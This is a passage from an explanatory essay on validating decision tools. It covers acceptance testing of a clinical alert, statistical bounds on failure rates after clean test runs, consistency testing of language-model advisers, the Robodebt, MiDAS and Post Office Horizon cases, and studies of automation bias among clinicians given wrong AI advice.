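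Hospitals can now rerun all their test cases in minutes. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* (Basit, Baldwin and colleagues, 2018) describes how a medical centre in Dallas built an alert for emergency nurses. A stroke may leave a patient unable to swallow properly, so a pill can end up in the lungs. The alert was meant to appear when a nurse scanned an oral medicine for a patient with a suspected stroke who hadn't yet had a swallowing check.

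The team wrote the tests before building the alert, in tables that nurses and doctors could read. At first every test failed, as expected, because the alert did not exist yet. The tests later caught that someone had set the alert to stay silent for two hours after a nurse dealt with it, instead of 24. Once the alert passed, the team added its tests to a collection that ran 6,126 checks on the hospital's software in 165 seconds.

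The team then ran the alert on live patients without displaying it to anyone, and found that it missed some patients. The rule checked only for scheduled oral medicines, but emergency staff often order medicines to take "as needed". The tests had passed because they compared the alert's settings with the written requirements, which had the same omission. The team corrected both the requirements and the rule, then ran the alert silently for about another day before turning it on.

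Basit and colleagues add that nobody reported a problem afterwards. Nurses complain when an alert appears where it shouldn't, so the lack of reports is good evidence that this wasn't happening. It is much weaker evidence that no patients were being missed, since a nurse who gets no alert has nothing to report.

Stored answers can also preserve a mistake. Suppose someone creates a regression test by running the three-rule system on the patient with a clearance of 45 and saving its answer, drug A. When a specialist later corrects the limit to 60, the test will fail, and a hurried programmer may conclude that the correction was wrong. A regression test shows that an answer has changed, but the change is a reason to suspect an error only if someone qualified approved the original answer.

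### What a clean result proves

A system eventually passes every test its developers have prepared. A simple formula shows how much this proves, at least under ideal conditions.

Suppose the system gives wrong advice to a fraction p of patients. It passes a case chosen at random with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long run without failure would be a remarkable piece of luck. The usual convention is to reject any value of p that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest value that survives satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

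p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this bound for small trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Cases, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Approximation 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% | 20% |
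| 38 | 7.6% | 7.9% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% | 0.1% |

Each of MYCIN's first two evaluations used 15 cases. Even if the experts had approved of every piece of advice, the results would have been compatible with a true error rate anywhere from zero to nearly one patient in five. Fifteen cases are too few to give a more precise estimate. Carter and Woolson similarly warn researchers against concluding that a treatment is harmless because nobody was harmed in a small trial.

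To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, you need 2,995 cases without a failure. The same calculation applies to testing factory parts, and the documentation of reliability, a software library for such calculations, gives the same number. The required number doesn't depend on how many combinations of inputs are possible, so a random sample of 2,995 is just as informative about a system with a million combinations as about one with 35 billion. But a sample of that size is unlikely to reveal a fault that affects one patient in 100,000.

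The most dangerous uses require an impractical amount of testing. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the requirements of an international safety standard. The strictest level for software that runs continuously requires fewer than one failure in 100 million hours. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes 300 million hours without failure, or about 34,000 years. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing could not establish the reliability of software on which lives depend.

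All these figures are based on the assumptions that the tests resemble actual use, that one case doesn't influence another, that the testers notice every failure, and that the system stays the same. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, a fair number of developers just want to "put in the numbers" from their records of past use, but this generally doesn't work.

They insist that the inputs in future use must have the same distribution as the inputs in the tests, not just a similar one. Some software has a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. Records of normal use won't include that combination. If the combination occurs occasionally in a new installation, the software will occasionally fail there, however many hours it ran without failure before. In another case, the developers assured assessors that a program didn't depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched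 on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

The three-rule system would fail this condition in a more ordinary way if it passed 3,000 consecutive cases at a clinic for students but was dangerous at a clinic for the elderly. Even a representative sample can miss the problem if the affected group is small. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, notes that the 3/n rule also applies to subgroups. If only 60 of the 3,000 patients have clearances between 30 and 60, a test with no failures puts the overall failure rate below 0.1%, but the bound for those 60 patients is 4.9%.

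For the same reason, testers can't use the formula on cases they chose for their power to expose faults. SYCOJET built its 38 cases to apply a set share of GIBUS's rules, not to sample satellite orbits at random, so the 7.6% in the table wouldn't have applied even if GIBUS had passed them all. A project needs chosen cases, such as values on both sides of each limit, to find faults, and a random sample of real patients to estimate how often the system fails. It should report the two sets of results separately.

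Test cases are not independent if they are variations on a few patients. For example, 15 versions of one meningitis case provide evidence closer to that of one test than 15 tests.

Detecting every failure is even harder in medicine, where two of MYCIN's evaluators agreed on only 59% of verdicts. If the people marking the answers notice only half of the failures, the failures they can see occur at half the true rate, so the upper bound on the true rate doubles. After 38 apparently clean cases, it would be 15.2%.

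Finally, the count starts again when somebody changes the rules. MYCIN's builders corrected its rules on their first hundred or so cases, and by the end the system presumably did well on all of them. The formula's 3% bound for n = 100 would not apply, because the builders had adjusted the rules to suit those cases. Only new cases could have shown how the system would do on the next patient.

### When the answers vary

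The formula also requires a deterministic program, one that always gives the same output for the same input. An ordinary rule engine is deterministic, so running a case twice adds no information. Advisers built on language models usually generate text partly at random, so they may answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Slightly rewording the question can also change whether the answer is right.

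Running each test case once doesn't show whether a system always fails on the same cases or could fail on any of them. Suppose two advisers are each right 80% of the time. One always fails on the same 20 cases out of 100, and the other has a 20% chance of failing on any case. A single run through the 100 cases would probably give them similar scores. But users of the first could learn which questions to avoid, while users of the second could ask each question several times and take the most common answer.

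Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency separately from accuracy by running each task several times. A task's consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its runs that succeed, and the overall score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds, 0.36 if four out of five succeed, and 0 if half succeed. It also scores 1 if every run fails, so a high score does not indicate accuracy. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that earlier studies in medicine and education found only a weak connection between consistency and correctness.

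The bound for clean results can also be applied to one question at a time. If a model answers a question about one patient correctly in ten separate runs, the chance that it gets the next run wrong could still be as high as 26%. Ten runs on each of 15 patients show how steady the model is on those patients, but the test still has only 15 cases, not 150, to represent everyone else.

Changes in wording need separate tests. Rabanser and colleagues rephrase instructions without changing their meaning, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan", and divide the accuracy on the new versions by the accuracy on the originals. They also change details of the environment, such as date formats, and simulate failures in software the model relies on. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) uses similar tests, on the grounds that real users reorder their requests, add irrelevant information and correct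 themselves halfway through.

Rabanser and colleagues applied their measures to 15 models released over two years. Accuracy rose considerably, but reliability improved only a little. They excluded harmful actions from the overall reliability score because a model that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would have an excellent average score.

Some of these tests need no expert to supply the right answer. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes an experiment on how urgently a chatbot tells people to seek care. The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only the patient's symptoms and history and one that added test results and examination findings. They then varied details such as the patient's race and sex. When such a detail makes no medical difference, changing it alone shouldn't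 change the advice. If the advice does change, the chatbot has failed, even if nobody knows which answer is right. The researchers still needed correct answers to catch advice that was consistent but wrong, such as telling everyone to stay at home, so they had physicians set the correct level of urgency for each scenario.

The right answer may also be a matter of degree. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on questions about breathing problems, counting both exact matches with the reference answer and other answers defined in advance as acceptable. ChatGPT-5.5 did best, with 77.3% exact matches, or 88.7% when acceptable answers were included. It recommended too little urgency in 4.7% of all responses, but in 8% of those about high-risk patients. For Grok 4.1, the figures were 13.3% and 22%. A hospital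 that saw only the overall figures would underestimate the danger to high-risk patients.

The mix of cases also affects the score. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89.11% accuracy for six models on 50 invented patients, 25 of whom needed to go to an emergency department at once. A program that sent everybody there would have scored 50%. The models recognised emergencies well, but more often confused patients who needed a routine appointment with those who could stay at home. The same models would probably score lower on a telephone advice line, where most callers have minor complaints.

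## What happens when the rule itself is wrong and officials trust the result?

When a government office tests a program, the expected answers may come from official policy. If the policy is wrong, a program that follows it will pass every test. Two public programs, one in Australia and one in Michigan, wrongly billed or accused large numbers of people in this way. Both applied a few fixed rules and were far simpler than MYCIN. A major fault in both was the use of an average.

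### Robodebt: dividing a year by 26

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed people should not have received. According to the official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the Department of Human Services proposed the scheme and the government adopted it as a budget measure in 2015. The inquiry also found that the scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year.

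People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office's figures usually covered much longer periods, often a whole year. To compare the two, the scheme spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights, a method known as income averaging.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and earns nothing for the next 13. She claims benefits only while she is out of work, and truthfully reports no earnings. The scheme divides her income for the year, A$26,000, by 26 and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no job.

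The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. In a simplified version, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. She was entitled to the full A$600 she received each fortnight. On the averaged income, the reduction would be 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450, leaving a benefit of only A$150. Over 13 fortnights, the scheme would calculate a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

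A program that divides by 26 as specified passes verification, and a search for anomalies finds nothing because the rule is consistent with the rest of the program. But the Royal Commission found that averaging, as the scheme used it, did not give accurate results or comply with the legal provisions for calculating income.

For someone who earns A$1,000 every fortnight, averaging gives the right answer, so the scheme would have passed every test if the test cases were all steady earners. But steady earners are not typical of people who go on and off benefits. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who studied the method for the commission, writes in Austaxpolicy that stable earnings are unlikely for the many people who don't work standard full-time hours. He singles out students, whose academic year doesn't coincide with the tax year.

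A mismatch between the two sets of figures was a fair reason to ask a person for payslips. The mistake was to treat the average as proof when the person didn't send them, even though some would have been at least five years old. In her preface to the commission's report, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes calls averaging "without other evidence" a "patently unreliable methodology".

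The robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records that the royal commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

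### MiDAS: from a mismatch to a finding of fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had obtained them by fraud. Government Technology reports that it ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, and decided cases dating back to 2007.

MiDAS checked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported, and averaging wages over a quarter could create false ones. A man might earn US$6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose his job, and claim benefits for the other seven. Averaged over the quarter, his wages come to US$500 a week, so he appears to have been working during the weeks he claimed benefits.

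Robodebt used its averages to claim money back, while MiDAS also issued findings of fraud against claimants. A federal appeals court described the procedure in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a case brought by accused claimants, whose account the court had to take as true at that stage. The system sent claimants a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If a claimant didn't answer within ten days, or the system classed the answer as unsatisfactory, it automatically made a finding of fraud. The penalty could be four times the amount of the benefits.

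So MiDAS had a second false rule, which treated silence as a sign of dishonesty. People who had found new jobs long before had little reason to keep checking their unemployment accounts, and those who did see the accusation might not understand it. A state audit in April 2016 found that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

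MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in the period. The state reviewed some of them and found that the system had been wrong 93% of the time (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). The 93% figure is for determinations made by the computer (Associated Press, 2017). The agency has acknowledged that MiDAS falsely accused about 20,000 people.

Staff had done some work on about 28,000 other findings. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). That error rate is much lower, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and it is still very high for accusations of fraud. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a quarter, so the bad rule had stayed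 in use even when staff were involved.

The US Department of Labor had disallowed the averaging, so the agency reversed these findings unless the employer could supply wages week by week, and employers often didn't. A reversal therefore doesn't prove that the claimant was honest. But the agency had called all of these claimants frauds before it had the weekly figures that could have shown whether they were.

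### Who could have noticed?

A lawyer could have caught the error in Robodebt by comparing the formula with the statute. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging didn't fit the legislation. The New Daily reports that the commission heard that officials ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal.

Welfare experts could have caught the error too. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017, and remembers thinking "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. His disbelief is understandable, because anyone who studies unemployment benefits knows that recipients have usually worked for only part of the year.

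The people who received the notices had the best evidence, since they knew when they had been out of work. Some appealed and won. Community Legal Centres Australia says that numerous decisions at the first level of the appeals tribunal rejected income averaging, yet the scheme continued until 2019. Each decision cancelled or changed only one person's debt. In testing terms, the tribunal had already traced the failures to income averaging, but the department corrected individual debts without fixing the rule.

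Robodebt had a pilot, but a pilot exposes a false rule only if someone independently works out what each person owes. If officials judge the pilot by how much debt the program identifies, false debts make it seem more successful. Robodebt was a budget measure, so officials had a financial reason to trust the output, as well as the usual human tendency to accept a computer's advice.

In Michigan, a lawyer could have objected that fraud requires intent, which an unanswered questionnaire doesn't show. A caseworker could have pointed out that people often lose their jobs mid-quarter. The accused were in a weaker position than those in Australia, because many didn't know that they had been accused or why.

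A trial on past cases would have been the surest check on MiDAS, and a very small one would have been enough to reveal an error this large. One investigator could have checked ten randomly chosen fraud findings by phone within a week. If 93% of findings were wrong, about nine of those ten would have been false accusations.

### Checking the knowledge before coding it

A false rule is easier to find before it is coded. This requires someone to write each rule in plain language and record its source, such as a section of an Act, a clinical trial or a named expert's judgement. For Robodebt, one entry would have read "fortnightly income is annual income divided by 26" and would have needed a legal source. A reviewer looking for one would have found provisions that set out a different rule.

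Someone other than the person who supplied the rule should review it, and should do more than read it and agree. A kidney specialist who reads "clearance below 30" may think it looks about right, but if you ask her at what clearance she would stop giving drug A before she has seen Rule 3, she will say 60. A panel of five specialists who each answer separately would expose the error more convincingly, and would also show whether specialists disagree about the correct number.

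Medical researchers have a well-established procedure for expert panels, the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method. Each member privately rates, from 1 to 9, how appropriate each treatment on a list is for particular kinds of patient. The members then meet, see how the ratings were spread, discuss their differences, and rate everything again in private, without having to agree. If the second ratings of a rule are still far apart, the rule isn't ready for a program that will apply it to everyone, or the program should at least send those cases to a person.

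Panels work less well when the whole profession shares a mistake, so the rule also needs to be checked against evidence. An analyst could have tested averaging against the fortnightly earnings of people who had been on benefits, by calculating how much those earnings varied over a year and how often the average differed from the real figure by enough to change a payment. Whiteford's report to the commission drew on data from the Department of Social Services, so the department had relevant records.

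The last check is to work through some closed cases by hand. For a debt scheme, experienced staff would take perhaps 50 old files that contain payslips and calculate the correct debts without seeing the proposed rule's results. A clerk can apply the rule with a calculator, so this check can be done before any code is written. The files should include students, casual workers and people who changed jobs. They should also include some cases with no proven overpayment, because a rule that wrongly found a debt in every file would still pass a test that used only proven overpayments.

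None of this is technically difficult, and all of it would have cost far less than Robodebt did. It is harder to give reviewers the authority to stop a faulty rule. The lawyers who objected to averaging had in effect done the validation and found the rule wrong, but they couldn't stop it. A review before release is of little use unless an unfavourable finding delays the release.

### Who pays for a false rule?

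The Australian government settled a class action in 2020 for a headline figure of A$1.2 billion. Most of that was cancelled debts and refunds of money it had wrongly taken, and only A$112 million was compensation. SBS reports that after the inquiry, Holmes advised against a new compensation scheme because she thought it would be too complex, and proposed higher welfare payments instead. The claimants went back to court with evidence the inquiry had uncovered, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay them another A$475 million.

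In Michigan, the claimants first had to establish that they could sue the state for damages. The state's Supreme Court ruled in their favour by four votes to three in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), holding that people could claim damages under the state constitution if the agency had deprived them of property without a fair process. The state settled for US$20 million later that year.

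These cases ended in settlements, so it remains unclear how a court would divide the blame among the officials who chose a rule, the contractors who built the software and the managers who kept using it. A court could start from the distinction between verification and validation. If a program does exactly what the customer specified but the specification is wrong, the contractor has a good defence and the customer is the natural one to pay. The contractor bears much more of the blame if the program departs from a sound specification.

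### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Britain's Post Office scandal was of the second kind. Horizon, the accounting system involved, recorded sales and cash at post office branches. It was not an expert system and had no expert's rules for identifying theft. Its bookkeeping principles were sound, but bugs in the software could make money seem to be missing. The Post Office held its subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, responsible for the shortfalls and prosecuted many of them. Horizon is relevant here because of how the courts treated its output.

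In England and Wales, courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Lawyers call this a rebuttable presumption. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made a computer record inadmissible unless the party using it showed that the computer had been operating properly.

The Post Office disliked that rule. According to the Law Gazette, it told the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, that it might need computerised accounts to prosecute subpostmasters and that cases could fail on "technical requirements". In 1997 the commission concluded that the section served no useful purpose and recommended its repeal, which took effect in 2000. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting. The High Court found in 2019 that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls,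 and in 2024 an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions.

Mason, in *The presumption that computers are reliable*, explains that the threshold for rebutting the presumption is low in principle, and that a successful challenge obliges the party relying on the record to prove that its source is sound. But a subpostmaster who wanted to show that Horizon had gone wrong needed its error logs and fault reports, which the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, controlled. In the House of Lords in March 2026, Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

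The old rule might not have saved the subpostmasters. Section 69 allowed a responsible person to certify that a computer was working, and the Post Office insisted for years that Horizon was. Some lawyers argue that proper disclosure would have prevented the wrongful convictions without any change to the presumption, since the prosecution already had a duty to hand over material that could help the defence. They are probably right about cases in which the Post Office had the relevant records, but disclosure offers less protection to a defendant who doesn't know which records to ask for.

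The case for the presumption is practical. Phone records, bank statements, breath tests and the times on security footage all come from computers, and almost nobody disputes most of them. If prosecutors had to prove in every case that each device was working, trials would slow down badly. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee writes the rules of procedure for the criminal courts, and the minutes of its *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) mention the "potentially severe consequences" of such a requirement.

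Reformers have mostly stopped asking for proof in every case. Baroness Chakrabarti's amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill would have abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, or if the court thought nobody reasonably could. The court would have had to satisfy itself that the evidence was reliable only when there was a reasonable challenge. This answers most of the practical objection, although judges would have had to decide which challenges were reasonable. CILEX, a professional body for lawyers, predicts in its response *Use of evidence generated by software* that practitioners would soon settle on what evidence was enough. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the Lords that France, Germany and India are all stricter about computer evidence and that their criminal courts still function.

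Probable Futures, a group of academics, would go further and put the burden of proving reliability on prosecutors and software developers. It is also concerned about systems that give probable matches, such as face recognition. A face recognition program can work exactly as intended and still pick out the wrong person, so asking whether the computer was "working correctly" won't catch this kind of error.

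With Robodebt, too, the government could have proved to a court that the computer was operating properly, because the program divided by 26 without error. It is more useful for a court to ask whether the output is reliable evidence of the fact in dispute. For this purpose, Chakrabarti's amendment, which refers to "reliability", is better worded than the presumption.

Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice issued a call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), in January 2025, with responses due that April. Nearly a year later, Lord Beamish complained in the Lords that ministers had filed the subject under "too hard to deal with". He also pointed out that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, the faulty accounting program that came before Horizon. Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment on 10 March 2026, after the minister,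 Baroness Levitt, indicated that she would deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules.

On 1 May the rule committee approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The draft is meant to improve compliance with two sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, one on business documents and one on computer output that depends on information from a person. The second already requires proof that the information was accurate. Better compliance would help when someone has typed in a wrong figure, but would do little about a bug that corrupts a correct one.

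Even that change had not arrived by the autumn. The *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which came into force on 5 October, left the rules on hearsay evidence unchanged. New rules of procedure may not be able to remove the presumption anyway, because it is part of the common law, which judges develop through their decisions. The committee accepted a similar limit on its powers in June, when it agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible. A defendant in England or Wales who thinks the computer is wrong still has to find some evidence of an error before the prosecution has to prove that the computer was right.

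## Can the person using the tool catch its mistakes?

Organisations that use decision tools often answer worries about errors by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. Michigan's unemployment agency had staff working on about 28,000 of its fraud findings, but it later overturned nearly half of those it reviewed. A human check helps only if the person rejects the tool's wrong advice without also rejecting much of its correct advice.

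### The cost of second-guessing

Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, used some simple probability to work out how good the person has to be. Suppose a tool gives right advice in 70% of cases, and its user is right in 60% when working alone. The user knows that the tool makes mistakes and doesn't want to follow it blindly, but can't tell good advice from bad, and in effect accepts half of it at random. After rejecting a piece of advice, the user has to solve the problem in whatever time is left, and is then right only 40% of the time. Together they are right with probability

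0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.55.

The user would have done better to ignore the tool (60%), and better still to obey it every time (70%).

Now suppose the user can judge the advice to some extent, accepting 70% of it when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. Accepting right advice contributes 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The user also rejects some right advice but finds the answer anyway (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.084), and rejects some wrong advice and replaces it with the right answer (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.084). The total is about 66%, which is better than the user alone but worse than the tool alone. To match the tool, the user would have to accept about 78% of the right advice and reject about 78% of the wrong advice.

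| User of a tool that is right 70% of the time | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Right after rejecting advice | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | – | 70% |
| Accepts half at random | 50% | 50% | 40% | 55% |
| Judges advice fairly well | 70% | 30% | 40% | 66% |
| Judges fairly well and loses no time | 70% | 30% | 60% | 74% |
| Judges advice very well | 90% | 10% | 40% | 77% |

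These results depend on the assumption that considering the advice uses up time. In the fourth row, which drops that assumption, the user is still right 60% of the time after rejecting advice, and a fairly good judge does better than the tool. A user who accepts half the advice at random is right 65% of the time, which is still worse than the tool. Extra time therefore makes a human check more useful, but the user still needs to be able to recognise bad advice.

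The model also assumes that a user who rejects advice is equally likely to find the right answer whether the advice was right or wrong. This assumption fails if the user and the tool tend to make the same mistakes, which is likely when the tool's rules came from people with the same training as the user. In the extreme case, the user can solve only problems that the tool also gets right, so rejecting wrong advice gains nothing. Lehner and colleagues thought the loss would be small, but their calculation also leaves out the time penalty. With the penalty included, the fairly good judge falls from 66% to 61%.

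Sometimes users only need to know their own limits. Suppose a user can correctly predict 70% of the time whether she would solve a problem alone. She works alone on the problems she expects to get right and follows the tool on the rest. If the prediction takes no time and her mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, she and the tool together are right 74% of the time.

These percentages are invented, and the model treats every answer as either right or wrong. But it shows that an experiment has to measure how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. The overall acceptance rate is not very informative, because the result depends on how differently people treat the two.

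### Professionals given wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough, even when the advice is wrong. Dijkstra's subjects and Will's engineers showed signs of it in the 1990s, and medical researchers have since measured its effect on decisions.

Some of the evidence comes from electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity that machines have long interpreted automatically. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), 105 hospital residents read the same trace. Some copies carried a false computer reading of acute ischaemia, meaning that part of the heart was short of blood. The false reading made no significant difference to how the residents interpreted the trace, but 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 10% of the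 others. The researchers would have missed this effect if they had asked only for an interpretation.

Doctors also miss the tool's mistakes in ordinary practice. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers 988 primary care patients in a Swedish region whose machine readings indicated one of these two heart rhythm disorders. The reading was false for 89. Doctors left 36 of the false readings uncorrected, and 12 patients ended up on blood thinners they didn't need.

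*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment with the largest effects, a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A real product with so many errors might soon lose its users' trust. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

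Language models can produce equally fluent arguments for wrong and right answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the planted errors scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. For the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%.

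These averages cover all six cases, but both groups had sound advice on three of them. If the whole gap in leading diagnoses arose on the other three, it was about 29 points there. Part of the gap is help that only the higher-scoring group received, because it had correct answers available. The trial had no group working without AI, so we can't tell how much of the gap was harm from bad advice.

Comparing users' accuracy when the tool is right with their accuracy when it is wrong can also mislead, because tools tend to fail on hard cases. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when their tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't. Some children in the second group may have been hard to diagnose with or without the tool. Planting the errors, as the Pakistani trial did, avoids this problem.

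### Does expertise protect people?

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared lay people with doctors. The 623 lay participants looked at photographs of skin and decided whether each showed melanoma or a harmless mole. An image-recognition program that was right on 10 of every 12 pictures gave them advice, and some also saw an explanation written by a language model. With the explanation, right advice raised their accuracy by 13.4 points and wrong advice lowered it by 21.1. With only the program's prediction and its confidence, right advice raised accuracy by 8.6 points and wrong advice lowered it by 14.6.

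The explanations helped on average only because the program was usually right. If people had reacted the same way to a program that was right less than about 61% of the time, they would have done worse with its advice and explanation than with no help.

A second group, of 153 primary care physicians, had to name the disease in a photograph. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, but it could not have lowered it much, because the task was so hard that their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without help. There is better evidence for what Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* calls the "firewall" of expertise in the comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task. A larger share of the students than of the physicians were right only when the program was right.

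A trial of pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, gives stronger evidence that expertise helps. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or about 2%, and that only 12 met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an error. This is encouraging for narrow tools used by experts in their own field, though a tool this accurate also leaves them few errors to catch.

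### People with a tool against the tool alone

Lehner's model predicts that people who decide for themselves whether to follow a tool's advice will often do worse than the tool would alone. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to check this. In the study, 46 physicians gave 736 answers to questions about skin disease. They then saw the answer of a language model that cites its sources, and could change their own.

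The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched to the tool's answer in 64.3% of the cases where only the tool had been right, and kept their own in 64.6% of the cases where only they had been right. They were therefore slightly worse judges of advice than the user in Lehner's example who accepts 70% of the right advice and rejects 70% of the wrong.

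The published counts imply that the tool was right for 644 of the 736 answers, or 87.5%. The physicians would have scored about five percentage points higher if they had accepted every answer from the tool. In 692 instances, or 94%, either the physician's first answer or the tool's was right, so physicians who always chose correctly between the two would have scored higher still.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the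 physicians without it.

Such results can also come from too little trust. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports on 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with an AI that was better than most of them. Their accuracy didn't improve on average, because they gave its output too little weight. Warning them to be more sceptical would probably have made them worse. A good countermeasure has to make people more suspicious of wrong advice in particular, but many raise or lower their suspicion of all advice.

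### Training and explanations

The physicians in the Pakistani trial had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, but planted errors still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have reduced the effect, but it didn't prevent it.

More specific instruction has worked in flight simulators. *Check the box!* reviews a study in which some participants were taught about automation bias and encouraged to verify the system's output. They did better than those who weren't. Adding a second person to the cockpit didn't help, because crews were just as prone to automation bias as individuals. A hospital that requires two signatures on a tool's recommendation may therefore gain less than it expects, particularly if both people have seen the recommendation.

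Explanations are the most popular remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were right 79.9% of the time with plain AI advice and 82.7% of the time when the advice came with explanations, though 20 of them got worse. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when visual explanations accompanied them.

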